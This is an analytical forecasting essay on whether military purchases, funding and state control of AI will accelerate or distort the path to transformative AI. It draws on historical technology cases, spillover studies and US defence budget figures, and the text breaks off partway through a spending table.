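# Forecasting whether military uses of AI will shape the path to transformative AI

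## What the forecast is about

The forecast is about how likely military involvement in artificial intelligence is to affect when transformative AI arrives, what kind of AI it is, or who controls it. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Armed forces buy AI, fund some of the research behind it, and monitor what rival forces do with it.

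Forecasting whether military uses of AI will shape the path to transformative AI requires estimating at least three probabilities, and the terms need to be defined first.

### The terms

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" in two ways for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The short definition is AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under the longer one, AI is transformative if it meets any of three conditions: it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition; it could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment or over half of all wages in 2016, for roughly what it costs to employ people; or it is central to a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives such a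 transition.

If autonomous weapons are what transforms the world, armed forces will have shaped the path almost by definition, so including the weapons route partly settles the question in advance. It is cleaner to forecast for the science and jobs routes and estimate the probability of the weapons route separately. That probability should probably be small, because a change must be very large to count as transformative. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution was much larger than the change from the Black Death or from either world war.

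Muehlhauser also pointed out that the effects may be more or less locked in long before they show, as the industrial revolution's may have been by 1810. So "arrival" has to mean the date when the systems exist, not the date when growth statistics change. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) criticizes even this as too loose, arguing that it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to bring about change on that scale. The objection is fair, and Karnofsky himself called his longer definition far from precise. But the vagueness matters less here than it would in a forecast of the arrival date, because this forecast is about the gap between two dates, and a vague threshold tends to shift both in the same direction.

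A frontier developer is a company training general AI models at or near the best current level. A forecast question is easier to settle later if it uses a legal definition, and a Californian transparency law provides one. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Under the law, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large" frontier developer also had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. As computing gets cheaper, companies well behind the leaders will cross the fixed 10^26 threshold, and the definitions themselves may change because the law requires a state agency to review them every year from 2027. A question that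 runs to 2030 would therefore do better to name the companies.

Militarisation here means growth in the role of armed forces as buyers, funders, users or owners of AI. Campaigners use the word more widely. Privacy International's *What is Militarisation of Tech?* includes arrests of Palestinians over social media posts, and its *Blurring the Line* adds companies that make tools for war and also deliver public services. A forecaster who counted all of that would find militarisation everywhere and learn little about frontier developers. Forecasters can measure the narrower kind by counting contracts and users, but they still have to find out whether it affects the path to transformative AI.

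### What armed forces use AI for

"Military AI" covers many uses, from combat to paperwork, and *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues for naming the specific use each time. The best-known American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. As NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI* describes it, machine-learning models identify objects in the incoming data and assign confidence scores to potential targets. The system then suggests weapons and ranks courses of action, and a human decides whether to approve them. According to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), US and Israeli forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, and the count reached 13,000 within a month.

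Other uses are less visible. *A Survey of Military AI Technologies* (Madhavan and Sahu, 2024) reports that Ukraine flies AI-equipped drones to map terrain and detect mines as well as to fight. In planning, Chinese researchers have used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that Russia, China and Israel are adopting systems that guide logistics, disinformation and cyber operations. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, the lead of a Pentagon task force says an AI agent it built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15.

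Far more people in the military probably use AI for office work than for all of these other purposes. GenAI.mil, the chatbot platform of the US Department of Defense (DoD, which the current administration calls the Department of War), had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September, the DoD began giving about 3 million staff access to ChatGPT and Grok on the platform (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*).

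The office figures matter for the forecast because the staff are using general models. In 2024 Madhavan and Sahu could set general AI aside and survey only "narrow" systems, those built for a single task. A better target recogniser had little to do with the path to transformative AI. Now the DoD is a customer for general models, so the companies that train them hear what it wants. But heavy use is weak evidence of influence. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. A forecaster could make a similar mistake by treating 13,000 targets or 1.7 million users as proof that frontier developers have changed what they are building.

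### Three claims inside "shape the path"

Each claim compares the actual world with a counterfactual one: the same companies, science and governments, but no armed force that wants AI.

Military demand accelerates transformative AI if the technology arrives earlier than it would have without that demand, and delays it if the technology arrives later. Any large order of chips presumably moves the date by a few days, so a claim of acceleration would be trivially true without a minimum shift. Half a year is a workable minimum.

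The distortion claim holds if military influence changes which AI companies build, how it behaves, or how openly and safely they work, even if T and T₀ are the same day. These changes can happen without a military customer directly asking for them. For example, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) raises the possibility that governments will restrict the movement of people, research and AI services as civilian advances gain military relevance.

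State control means that a government owns, runs or commands a leading AI project. Military influence is the cause only if the government would not have taken control without its armed forces' demand for AI.

Acceleration, distortion and state control don't always occur together. If the DoD bought huge volumes of unmodified commercial models, and the sellers spent the income on bigger training runs, that would speed up AI development without distorting it. A contract clause can change what a model refuses to do without affecting when transformative AI arrives. A government that took over a laboratory, required security clearances and lost many of the laboratory's foreign researchers could easily end up with state control, distortion and delay at once.

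Combining the three claims into one forecast hides most of the information. Suppose a forecaster gives acceleration 10%, distortion 50% and state control 5% (invented numbers). The chance that at least one is true is between 50%, if the two less likely claims come true only alongside distortion, and 65%, if no two come true together. A forecast of "about 55% that military uses will shape the path" could then be correct, but the reader would learn almost nothing from it about acceleration or state control.

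### Why nobody can observe the comparison

No later data on contracts or models will reveal T₀, because history runs only once. Reasoning about it also requires some decisions, including the date from which to imagine military demand removed. Madhavan and Sahu note that the US Air Force funded the Logic Theorist, one of the first AI programs, in 1956. If military demand were removed from that year on, there might be no recognisable AI field left to compare with. A date of 1 January 2026 is more useful because it leaves the existing companies in place and limits the question to what armed forces change from then on.

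The other difficulty is substitution. If the DoD did not use certain engineers and chips, a bank or a drug company would use them instead. Subtracting military money from the total would therefore overstate the military's effect, perhaps by a lot. Estimating how much requires evidence on military spending.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Forecasters can compare developers that hold defence contracts with those that don't, although companies that seek such contracts differ from the rest anyway. They can also look at what changed just after a military demand arrived. These methods work better for some claims than for others. State control is fairly easy to see because ownership and command are legally documented, and only the motive is open to dispute. Contract terms and model behaviour are often public, but sometimes classified. Acceleration can't be observed directly, so estimates of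 it should have wider error bars than estimates of the other two.

### What counts as military

Governments also want AI for reasons unrelated to the military. Economic rivalry between nations and general AI policy are easy to mistake for military influence, and official documents combine them with military aims. For example, President Trump's Executive Order 14179 lists the aims of American AI dominance as "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security", and a subsidy for data centres could serve any of these.

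A forecaster can test whether a decision counts as military by asking whether it would have gone the same way if armed forces had no use for AI. A decision driven by fear of a rival's weapons counts, but one driven by fear of its exports doesn't. Many decisions, such as export controls on advanced chips, have mixed motives. For these, the forecaster can estimate the chance that the decision would have been made anyway. If that chance is 60%, the controls count as 0.4 of a military case.

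The DoD's demand for "any lawful use" language in AI contracts does count, because there would be no such clause without a military customer. In its AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, the department told its acquisition chief to put the language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (Department of War, 2026). It also made delivery of new models within 30 days of public release a primary criterion for purchases. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, objected to two applications, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the DoD designated the company a supply chain risk, an appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September, and the department has stopped using its products. In a separate case, a California judge sided with Anthropic against broader federal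 restrictions.

The cause in this case is plainly military, but the size of its effect is still uncertain. Anthropic held to its objections and lost the DoD as a customer, so any distortion would have to occur at rivals that accept the clause. The DoD's staff use special versions of the models, which ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* lists as ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. The changes would have little effect on the path to transformative AI unless they spread from those versions to the models everyone else uses.

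California's SB 53 does not count as military influence. The state could have passed the same law if no army wanted AI, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. SB 53 does affect how openly and safely frontier developers work. Large ones must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and all must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also covers models that help someone make chemical or nuclear weapons. A tally of "government pressure on AI companies" would include both this law and the DoD's clause, so it would overstate military influence.

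### The forecaster's tools

Four basic tools do most of the work. The numbers in the examples are again made up.

A base rate is how often something happened in comparable past cases. If armed forces clearly changed when 3 out of 12 comparable technologies arrived, the base rate is 25%, and anyone who forecasts 60% for AI should explain what makes AI different.

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event given that another happens. Suppose a US government takeover of a leading developer has a 20% chance if the US and China go to war and a 3% chance if they don't, and war has a 10% chance. The overall forecast is then 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 3%, or 4.7%. Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as causal ones. Transformative AI may be more likely to arrive early given high military spending only because exciting progress attracts military money, in which case cutting the money would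 not delay it.

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide how a question is answered. "Will the US military rely on frontier AI?" has none. The criteria are nearly complete in "Will GenAI.mil have at least 2.5 million users on 31 December 2027, by the DoD's own published count?", but it still needs a rule on whether someone who logged in once counts as a user. There is no sharp line between good questions and hopeless ones. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, contains both kinds, and another copy of the list, *Long list of AI questions*, calls the line between them "fairly arbitrary".

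The Brier score measures how accurate the forecasts were. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Brier's original formula adds up the errors for both outcomes, which doubles these figures, so scores from different sources may not be comparable. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If they believe q but state p, their expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q.

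A forecast of acceleration cannot be given a Brier score, because the outcome o would depend on T₀, which nobody can observe. Forecasters can score themselves only on related questions whose answers can be observed, so they start with history, which supplies the base rates. Next they examine the routes by which armed forces could have an effect: their money, the fear of a rival's forces, the demands of military customers, and takeovers of leading projects or attacks on them. They then choose indicators, weighing each by its likelihood ratio (how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false), and check how earlier forecasts about military AI turned out. They can then write the resolvable questions and join the answers in a conditional tree, a diagram of linked questions in which each probability depends on earlier answers.

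## How often armed forces shaped earlier technologies

The nearest thing to a ready-made list of comparable cases comes from Vernon Ruttan, an economist at the University of Minnesota. Ruttan (2006), in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, examined six general-purpose technologies, meaning technologies that raise productivity across many industries. He argued that American military research and purchases mattered to all six:

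- **Aircraft.** The US Army bought its first plane from the Wright brothers in 1907. In the late 1940s Boeing doubted that sales of a commercial jet would cover the cost of developing one, until an Air Force contract for a jet tanker solved the problem and led to the Boeing 707. Ruttan's verdict is that jet airliners would have arrived much more slowly without military support.
- **Nuclear power.** The Army ran the wartime bomb project, and a Navy submarine reactor led to the first American power station of its type. Ruttan thinks nobody can understand the industry apart from its military origins.
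- **Computers.** The Army paid for ENIAC, the first all-purpose electronic digital computer. The Korean War brought IBM into the commercial computer market, and an Air Force air-defence project played a critical part in its decision to build transistorised machines.
- **Semiconductors.** A private laboratory invented the transistor, but military demand pushed the industry quickly down its learning curve (the fall in unit cost as producers gain experience).
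- **The internet.** The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), built the network that became the internet. In Ruttan's view no other organisation, public or private, was prepared to pay for it.
- **Space.** An Army missile agency launched the first US satellite in 1958, and secret surveillance satellites led to advances in weather forecasting and earth observation.

Ruttan concluded that each industry would have been "substantially delayed" without military support. He also described two technologies that emerged without it. Thomas Edison and other private investors developed electric power, which accounted for close to half of US productivity growth between the early 1920s and the late 1950s. Foundations and civilian agencies paid for most of the early research behind biotechnology, and when defence agencies became interested in biological weapons, they had to seek expertise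 from university and health laboratories.

At face value, six of the eight cases are hits. But calling a technology "substantially delayed" depends on a judgment about what would have happened otherwise, and the two cases with the best evidence show how much that judgment can obscure.

### Semiconductors

*Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND Graduate School paper, compiles the US government's share of semiconductor sales. *The Integrated Circuit*, a chapter of the online History of Computer Communications, has the same figures for integrated circuits, which put many components on one piece of silicon.

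| Year | Government share of all semiconductor shipments | Government share of integrated circuit shipments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1955 | 38% | |
| 1960 | 48% | |
| 1962 | 39% | 100% |
| 1963 | 35% | 94% |
| 1964 | 28% | 85% |
| 1965 | 28% | 72% |
| 1966 | 27% | 53% |
| 1967 | 27% | 43% |
| 1968 | 25% | 37% |
| 1970 | 21% | |
| 1973 | 6% | |
| 1977 | 12% | |

"Government" includes the space agency NASA, the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA and the aviation regulator, so these shares are upper limits on the military's share. A trade magazine, Electronics World (1965), put the military share of integrated circuit sales in 1964 at about 65%, against 85% for the whole government in the table. NASA's purchases for the Apollo spacecraft may explain much of the gap. Ruttan's own figure is harder to reconcile with the table. He wrote that defence accounted for almost 80% of semiconductor sales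 as late as 1960, but the table gives 48% for the whole government. I trust the table more because it gives dollar amounts for each year and cites the official statistics behind them.

The government's share fell because the commercial market grew much faster than the government's purchases, which rose from $15 million in 1955 to $536 million in 1977.

Early military purchases didn't produce the transistor or the integrated circuit. Bell Labs wanted the transistor for telephone exchanges, and it feared that the military would classify the device, so it didn't tell them about it until a week before the public announcement. Each armed service then ran its own programme to shrink electronics. The Army spent $26 million on "micromodules", the Navy worked on thin films, and the Air Force pursued molecular electronics, but none of these led to the integrated circuit. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments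 built the first one in 1958 without government funding, although Slomovic thinks Texas Instruments had military buyers in mind.

The government mattered more once the integrated circuit existed. Private buyers were sceptical, and IBM decided against integrated circuits for its new 360 series of computers. (Ruttan wrote that the 360 did use them, which is another reason to check his details.) In 1962 NASA chose integrated circuits for the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force soon did the same for the Minuteman II missile. These orders let manufacturers learn by producing in volume, and costs fell. The military also insisted on a second supplier for each part, which spread know-how between firms. According to Electronics World, many components cost over $100 at first, but by 1965 industrial customers could buy some circuits for a dollar.

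Slomovic nevertheless estimated that government intervention had "at best" created the industry a few years early. Without it, telephone exchanges would still have needed transistors, and computers would eventually have become too large and unreliable to wire by hand. She was cautious about even this estimate, because new uses and new capabilities drove each other. But a few years is well above the half-year minimum for acceleration, so semiconductors count as a hit.

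The same industry provides a second, later test. By the late 1970s chipmakers had turned to commercial customers, and the military was struggling to get the most advanced chips. In 1979 the Defense Department started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme, whose cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. The first round of contractors delivered working chips, but by 1988 only one weapon system, the F-111D jet, was getting them. Intel had refused to take part, partly because of the security restrictions, and by then was about to release a chip with over a million transistors. Slomovic thought the programme may have sped up some firms, but that the industry was already heading in the same direction.

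Military funding therefore seems to have had much less effect when the military was one customer among many. The 1979 episode looks like a better guide to AI than the 1962 one, because private customers and investors already pay for frontier models.

### Nuclear reactors

Armed forces can also change which version of a technology is adopted. In 1950 the US Navy decided to develop a light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water as its coolant, for its first nuclear submarine. The civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, followed directly from that decision. In 1962 seven prototype commercial plants of various designs were running. By the mid-1960s experimentation had ended, and two light-water designs, from Westinghouse and General Electric, had become the industry standards. Electricity companies did little to support the alternatives because, as Ruttan put it, they thought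 of a reactor as just another way to boil water.

Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, used this history to illustrate a theory of technological lock-in. In this theory, when a technology improves as more people use it, a small lead attracts more buyers, which enlarges the lead, and an inferior design can take the whole market. Cowan reported that light-water reactors were considered inferior to other designs and attributed their dominance largely to early adoption and heavy development, which the Navy had started.

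To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the first light-water plant costs 100, a rival's first plant would cost 90, and each doubling in the number of plants built cuts a design's cost by 15%. After three doublings, the eighth light-water plant costs 100 × 0.85³, or about 61. The next customer compares 61 with 90 and buys light water. The rival would have been 10% cheaper at every stage if the two had been built in equal numbers, but no single customer has a reason to pay for its early plants.

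This is distortion. The bomb project is also a clear case of state control, since the Army commanded the work and built three new cities for it. Acceleration is harder to judge. Without the war, a working power reactor would probably have come later. But the expansion of nuclear power in the United States stopped by the end of the 1970s over safety, health and environmental concerns, and Ruttan considered the reactors of the 1960s no longer commercially viable. If a slower civilian programme had chosen a better design, nuclear power might have become a large and lasting source of energy sooner than it did. I don't see how anyone could settle this, so I leave acceleration as unclear, although Ruttan counts nuclear power as a case of it.

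### Strategic Computing

The US military has also tried to speed up AI directly. Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme. Its planners wanted machines that could see, understand speech and reason, and they tried to advance chips, computer architecture and AI software together. They chose three military applications to drive the research: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots, and a battle-management system for the Navy. The programme helped to advance parallel computing, among other things, but it did not produce machine intelligence.

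For Minuteman, the Air Force bought a device that already worked in a laboratory but was too expensive for anyone else, whereas DARPA was trying to buy something that nobody knew how to build. Heavy spending can bring down the cost of a working device fairly predictably, but it is a much less reliable way to produce the ideas needed to build a new one.

It isn't clear which of these precedents current AI resembles most. Developers have a method that works and improves with more spending, which makes current AI more like the integrated circuit than like the AI of 1983. But transformative AI may still need ideas that nobody has had, in which case Strategic Computing is the better precedent. The programme is weak evidence about long-run effects, because the researchers it trained may have contributed to later progress.

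### What the spillover studies measure

Case histories can't show the average effect of military money. Economists have tried to estimate it by studying whether defence research draws in private research ("crowding in") or displaces it ("crowding out").

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, estimated how government research funding affects private research, using data on 26 industries in OECD countries over 23 years and on French firms from 1980 to 2015. Because governments may fund industries that are already promising, where private research would have grown anyway, they predicted each industry's defence funding from the national total and the industry's fixed share of it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for instance, US defence research rose for reasons unrelated to any industry's prospects, but aerospace received far more of the increase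 than textiles did. Changes in predicted funding should therefore be close to random with respect to an industry's prospects.

Moretti and colleagues' preferred estimate is an elasticity of 0.518, so 10% more government-funded research leads to about 5% more privately funded research. In US aerospace, $3.0 billion of defence research in 2002 led to an estimated $1.9 billion of additional private research spending. For the whole US economy, they estimated that private research spending was $85 billion higher than it would have been without defence research. The final version of their paper, published in 2025, uses the same two datasets and the same method of prediction.

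The effect on productivity is much smaller. US defence research grew by a third between 2001 and 2004, which raised annual productivity growth by an estimated 0.005 percentage points. This estimate doesn't compare defence research with civilian public research, which might raise productivity as much or more.

The main objection is that military research crowds out private research, which is likely when specialised engineers are scarce. Moretti and colleagues found that defence research funding instead increased private research on average. This is good evidence against crowding out in general, but weaker evidence about frontier AI, where the small number of researchers and limited supply of advanced chips may be the kind of bottleneck that causes it. Defence build-ups also bring weapons orders, and firms may do their own research to win them, so the estimate could partly reflect expected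 sales rather than research funding.

There is also a mathematical reason not to apply the 0.518 figure to AI. The estimated relationship is

ln R = α ln S + other factors,

where R is private research spending, S is government-funded research spending a year earlier, and α is the elasticity. One extra government dollar then brings in α × R/S private dollars. In aerospace R and S are of similar size, and the result is about 64 cents. If private spending in some field were 100 times government spending, the same formula would give about $52 for every government dollar, which is hard to believe. The elasticity comes from industries where governments pay for a meaningful part of the research, and I wouldn't use it far outside that range.

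US research funding during the Second World War was a much larger shock. The Office of Scientific Research and Development signed over 2,200 contracts worth roughly $7.4 billion in current dollars, according to NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020). *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) traced all the inventions that came out of this funding. It found that the funding set off technology clusters around the country, bringing more high-tech start-ups and jobs, with effects that lasted until at least the 1970s. The American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* gives the example of Route 128 outside Boston, the country's leading technology corridor before Silicon Valley.

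Growth in a cluster doesn't show how much earlier any technology arrived, because it may partly come at the expense of other places. Gross and Sampat concluded that the wartime research permanently moved American innovation towards the technologies it had funded, which is more relevant here. This suggests that distortion isn't limited to reactors, although the shift they found took a world war to produce.

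### Counting the cases

The table below applies the three claims to Ruttan's six technologies and his two contrast cases. I count a technology as state-controlled if a military body owned or ran the leading project when the technology first worked. "Private start" means private money paid for the original invention.

| Technology | Private start | Acceleration | Distortion | State control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
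| Aircraft | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Nuclear power | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Computers | No | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Semiconductors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Internet | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Space | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Electric power | Yes | No | No | No |
| Biotechnology | No | No | No | No |

Some entries are debatable. Military buyers wanted silicon transistors because germanium ones failed at high temperatures, and their demand could count as distortion. I marked this entry "no" because silicon also turned out to be better for integrated circuits, so the industry would probably have switched anyway.

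Acceleration occurred in 5 of the 8 cases (63%), state control in 3, and distortion clearly in 1, while 2 cases show no military influence. The acceleration rate depends a little on how the technologies are grouped. It is 5 in 6 among Ruttan's own technologies, and would be 4 in 5 if computers and semiconductors were combined, as Ruttan did in an earlier paper.

AI already runs mainly on private money, so the most relevant earlier technologies are those that started privately. Armed forces accelerated two of these three, aircraft and semiconductors, but not electric power. That rate is close to the rate for the full set, but the rate of state control falls to 0 in 3.

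But private invention is a loose standard, because in both hits the military became a major customer while the private market was small or hesitant. A stricter standard is that private customers already dominated when the military push began. Electric power and chips in 1979 (counted as a separate episode) meet it, and neither shows clear acceleration. The jet airliner is borderline, because airlines already existed but weren't expected to buy enough jets to repay Boeing's investment. Including it gives one hit in three cases.

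With so few cases, the raw fractions are too extreme to use as probabilities. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple correction in which the estimated chance of another hit, after s hits in n cases, is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

| Cases kept | Acceleration, raw | Acceleration, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All eight | 5 in 8 | 60% |
| Private start | 2 in 3 | 60% |
| Private customers dominant | 0 in 2 | 25% |
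| The same, with jet airliners | 1 in 3 | 40% |

Changing the comparison class therefore lowers the base rate from 60% to 25%, and anyone who gives one figure without naming its class hides most of the disagreement.

### Selection bias

All of these rates are probably too high because of how Ruttan selected the cases. His stated aim was to show that military spending had been a major source of technology, and he chose technologies that had succeeded, so the list leaves out Strategic Computing and the micromodules. It also under-represents successful technologies with little military involvement. Adding just the telephone and the motor car, which private firms developed mainly for private customers, would reduce the rate of 5 in 8 to 5 in 10.

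The book also covers only the United States after the Second World War, as a *Review article* in *The Economics of Peace and Security Journal* noted. The article judged the research too casual to support the book's conclusions. By Ruttan's own account, defence dominated American technology development early in that period. Almost any new technology would therefore have received some military money, whether or not the money made a difference.

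Other biases lead researchers to underestimate the military's influence. Ruttan admitted that in an earlier book he had failed to recognise the military's role even though it was "sitting there in plain sight". Secrecy can also hide influence. For example, the CIA's director at first allowed details of the Corona spy satellite to be passed on only by word of mouth. I think the selection of successes is the bigger problem, but I'm not sure by how much.

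Ruttan thought defence purchases were unlikely to become an important source of revolutionary technologies again without a major war, because defence procurement had fallen to less than half of its 1985 peak and the armed forces had turned to shorter-term needs. These reasons are somewhat dated now that military interest in AI has grown, but a major war is still worth including as a separate scenario in the forecast.

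The historical cases include military influence from a technology's first years, when a single buyer could matter most, while the forecast counts only military influence from 1 January 2026 on. This difference should lower the estimate further.

For acceleration by at least half a year, I would start from the stricter class's rate of 25% to 40% and reduce it to roughly 15% or 20% to account for selection and the late start. For distortion, the corrected rate ranges from 20%, counting only reactors, to 60%, counting every unclear case. The range is wide mainly because Ruttan asked about speed, and few people have studied the other technologies the way Cowan studied reactors. For state control, the rate among privately started cases is 0 in 3, or 20% under Laplace's rule. That is the lowest estimate the rule allows with three cases, so I would treat it as a ceiling and expect evidence specific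 to AI to lower it.

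## Whether military money speeds up frontier AI

The historical cases suggest a roughly 15% to 20% chance that armed forces bring transformative AI forward by at least half a year. For their money to have this effect, armed forces must want AI and therefore pay for models, buy computers, supply data and support specialists. These inputs must add to what frontier developers would have had anyway, and enough of them must go into general models rather than drones. The extra inputs must then bring new capabilities sooner, with a total gain of at least half a year.

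Whether military spending on AI speeds up frontier development depends on how large that spending is compared with private investment and how much of it goes to general-purpose models. Public figures allow rough estimates of both.

Data is probably the least important input. Banner and Backbone, a newsletter, describes a platform that Palantir and Ukraine's defence ministry launched in January to train military AI on battlefield data. Such data is valuable for recognising a tank from the air, but it probably does little to help a model write software or do research.

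### Contracts and ceilings

In July 2025 the DoD gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a multi-step task with little supervision.

If a contract is worth "up to" $200 million, that figure is its ceiling, the most that the government may order under it. An obligation is a legal commitment to pay a particular sum. Agencies often make these commitments order by order and pay the cash later. A department can sign such a contract, order $5 million of work and then order nothing more.

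Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* found that federal agencies had obligated only $7.2 billion on AI contracts with a potential value of $91.8 billion, or about 8%. The DoD held 98.9% of the potential value, so this figure is almost entirely military. The 8% should rise as the contracts age, and some contracts get close to their ceilings. Banner and Backbone found a Navy drone project on which the government had committed $201.9 million out of a possible $231.6 million. But Brookings found many vendors with only one or two contracts, and concluded that the government was still experimenting.

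Even on the generous assumption that the DoD paid each developer the full $200 million within a single year, the payment would be a small fraction of Anthropic's or OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year). *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) put Anthropic's figure above $65 billion by the end of July, and *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026) put OpenAI's above $40 billion. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that the four companies planned 77% more capital spending than in 2025.

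| Military or federal money | Compared with | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One full award, $0.2 billion | Anthropic's annualised revenue | 0.3% |
| One full award, $0.2 billion | OpenAI's annualised revenue | 0.5% |
| All four awards, $0.8 billion | Capital spending of the four technology companies | 0.1% |
| All federal AI obligations, $7.2 billion | Capital spending of the four technology companies | 1.0% |

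The row for Anthropic is now hypothetical, because the DoD has stopped using Anthropic's products. The money probably mattered more to xAI, a younger company with fewer paying customers. The last row gives an upper limit, since the $7.2 billion built up over more than one year and much of it went to companies that don't train frontier models.

Classified contracts could add to these figures, but even secret spending ten times as large as all four awards combined would be about 1% of the capital spending.

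### The fiscal 2027 request

The DoD has asked Congress for much more in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The largest increase is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which oversees drones and other unmanned systems. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that DAWG's budget would rise from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion, while Task & Purpose put the request at nearly $54 billion. The difference of about $1 billion may be the part that would come through the ordinary budget.

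The rest depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. Breaking Defense (2026) called the Department of War's reliance on this procedure a bet. The department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $350 billion through reconciliation, including $102.5 billion for autonomy and AI. Of that $102.5 billion, $53.6 billion is for drones and $46.0 billion is for "sovereign" AI infrastructure.

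Other reports give smaller figures for AI computing. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan for government-owned supercomputers and secure data centres, and Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* covers a single procurement line. Both amounts are probably part of the $46 billion, so adding them to it would count the same money twice.

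By early December most of this money looked unlikely to arrive. Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, had said in June that another reconciliation bill with defence money was "not an option" (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). In late October, defence officials were working on a total budget closer to $1.1 trillion than to the $1.5 trillion the president wanted (Rainey, 2026, *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request*, drawing on Politico's reporting). The Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. Banner and Backbone reported that Adam Smith, who is likely to chair the House Armed Services Committee, wants to hold defence spending to $1 trillion.

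President Trump renewed his call for the $350 billion on 12 November (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*), and on 2 December he insisted that the $1.5 trillion defense request could not be cut. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that, at that point, the two chambers had not agreed on spending totals, reconciliation appeared to have reached a dead end, and the government faced a shutdown on 11 December.

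The ordinary spending bills give a better idea of what the DoD will get. The House committee's version has $1 billion for DAWG (MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*). The Senate committee's version adds $3 billion for DAWG (MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*). MeriTalk's summary of the Senate bill lists no money for AI computing. Even $1 billion would be more than four times what DAWG received in fiscal 2026, but it is less than 2% of the request.

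The DoD could move money from elsewhere. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in June that it would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying cheap autonomous ones. That would protect drone purchases but do little for general models.

### How much would reach general models

A drone has to run its software on a small computer that draws little power, often while an enemy jams its radio link, so its models are small and specialised. Most of the drone money wouldn't buy software. The Department of War's plan would spend $16.9 billion on vehicles and industrial capacity, $14.4 billion on defence against enemy drones, $13.5 billion on logistics, and only $4.5 billion on the software and controls that let autonomous systems work together.

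The $46 billion for infrastructure is harder to classify. It would pay for government-owned computing centres, including a "strategic training core", and for portable computers near the front. Some would go to facilities that contractors own and run. Frontier developers would gain if the government licensed their models to run on these machines or let them use the machines for training, but not from a new secure facility used only for image recognition.

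The percentages below are rough judgments about how much of each sum might reach general models, on the assumption that Congress grants everything.

| Item | Request | Share for general models | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drones | $53.6 billion | 0–2% | $0–1.1 billion |
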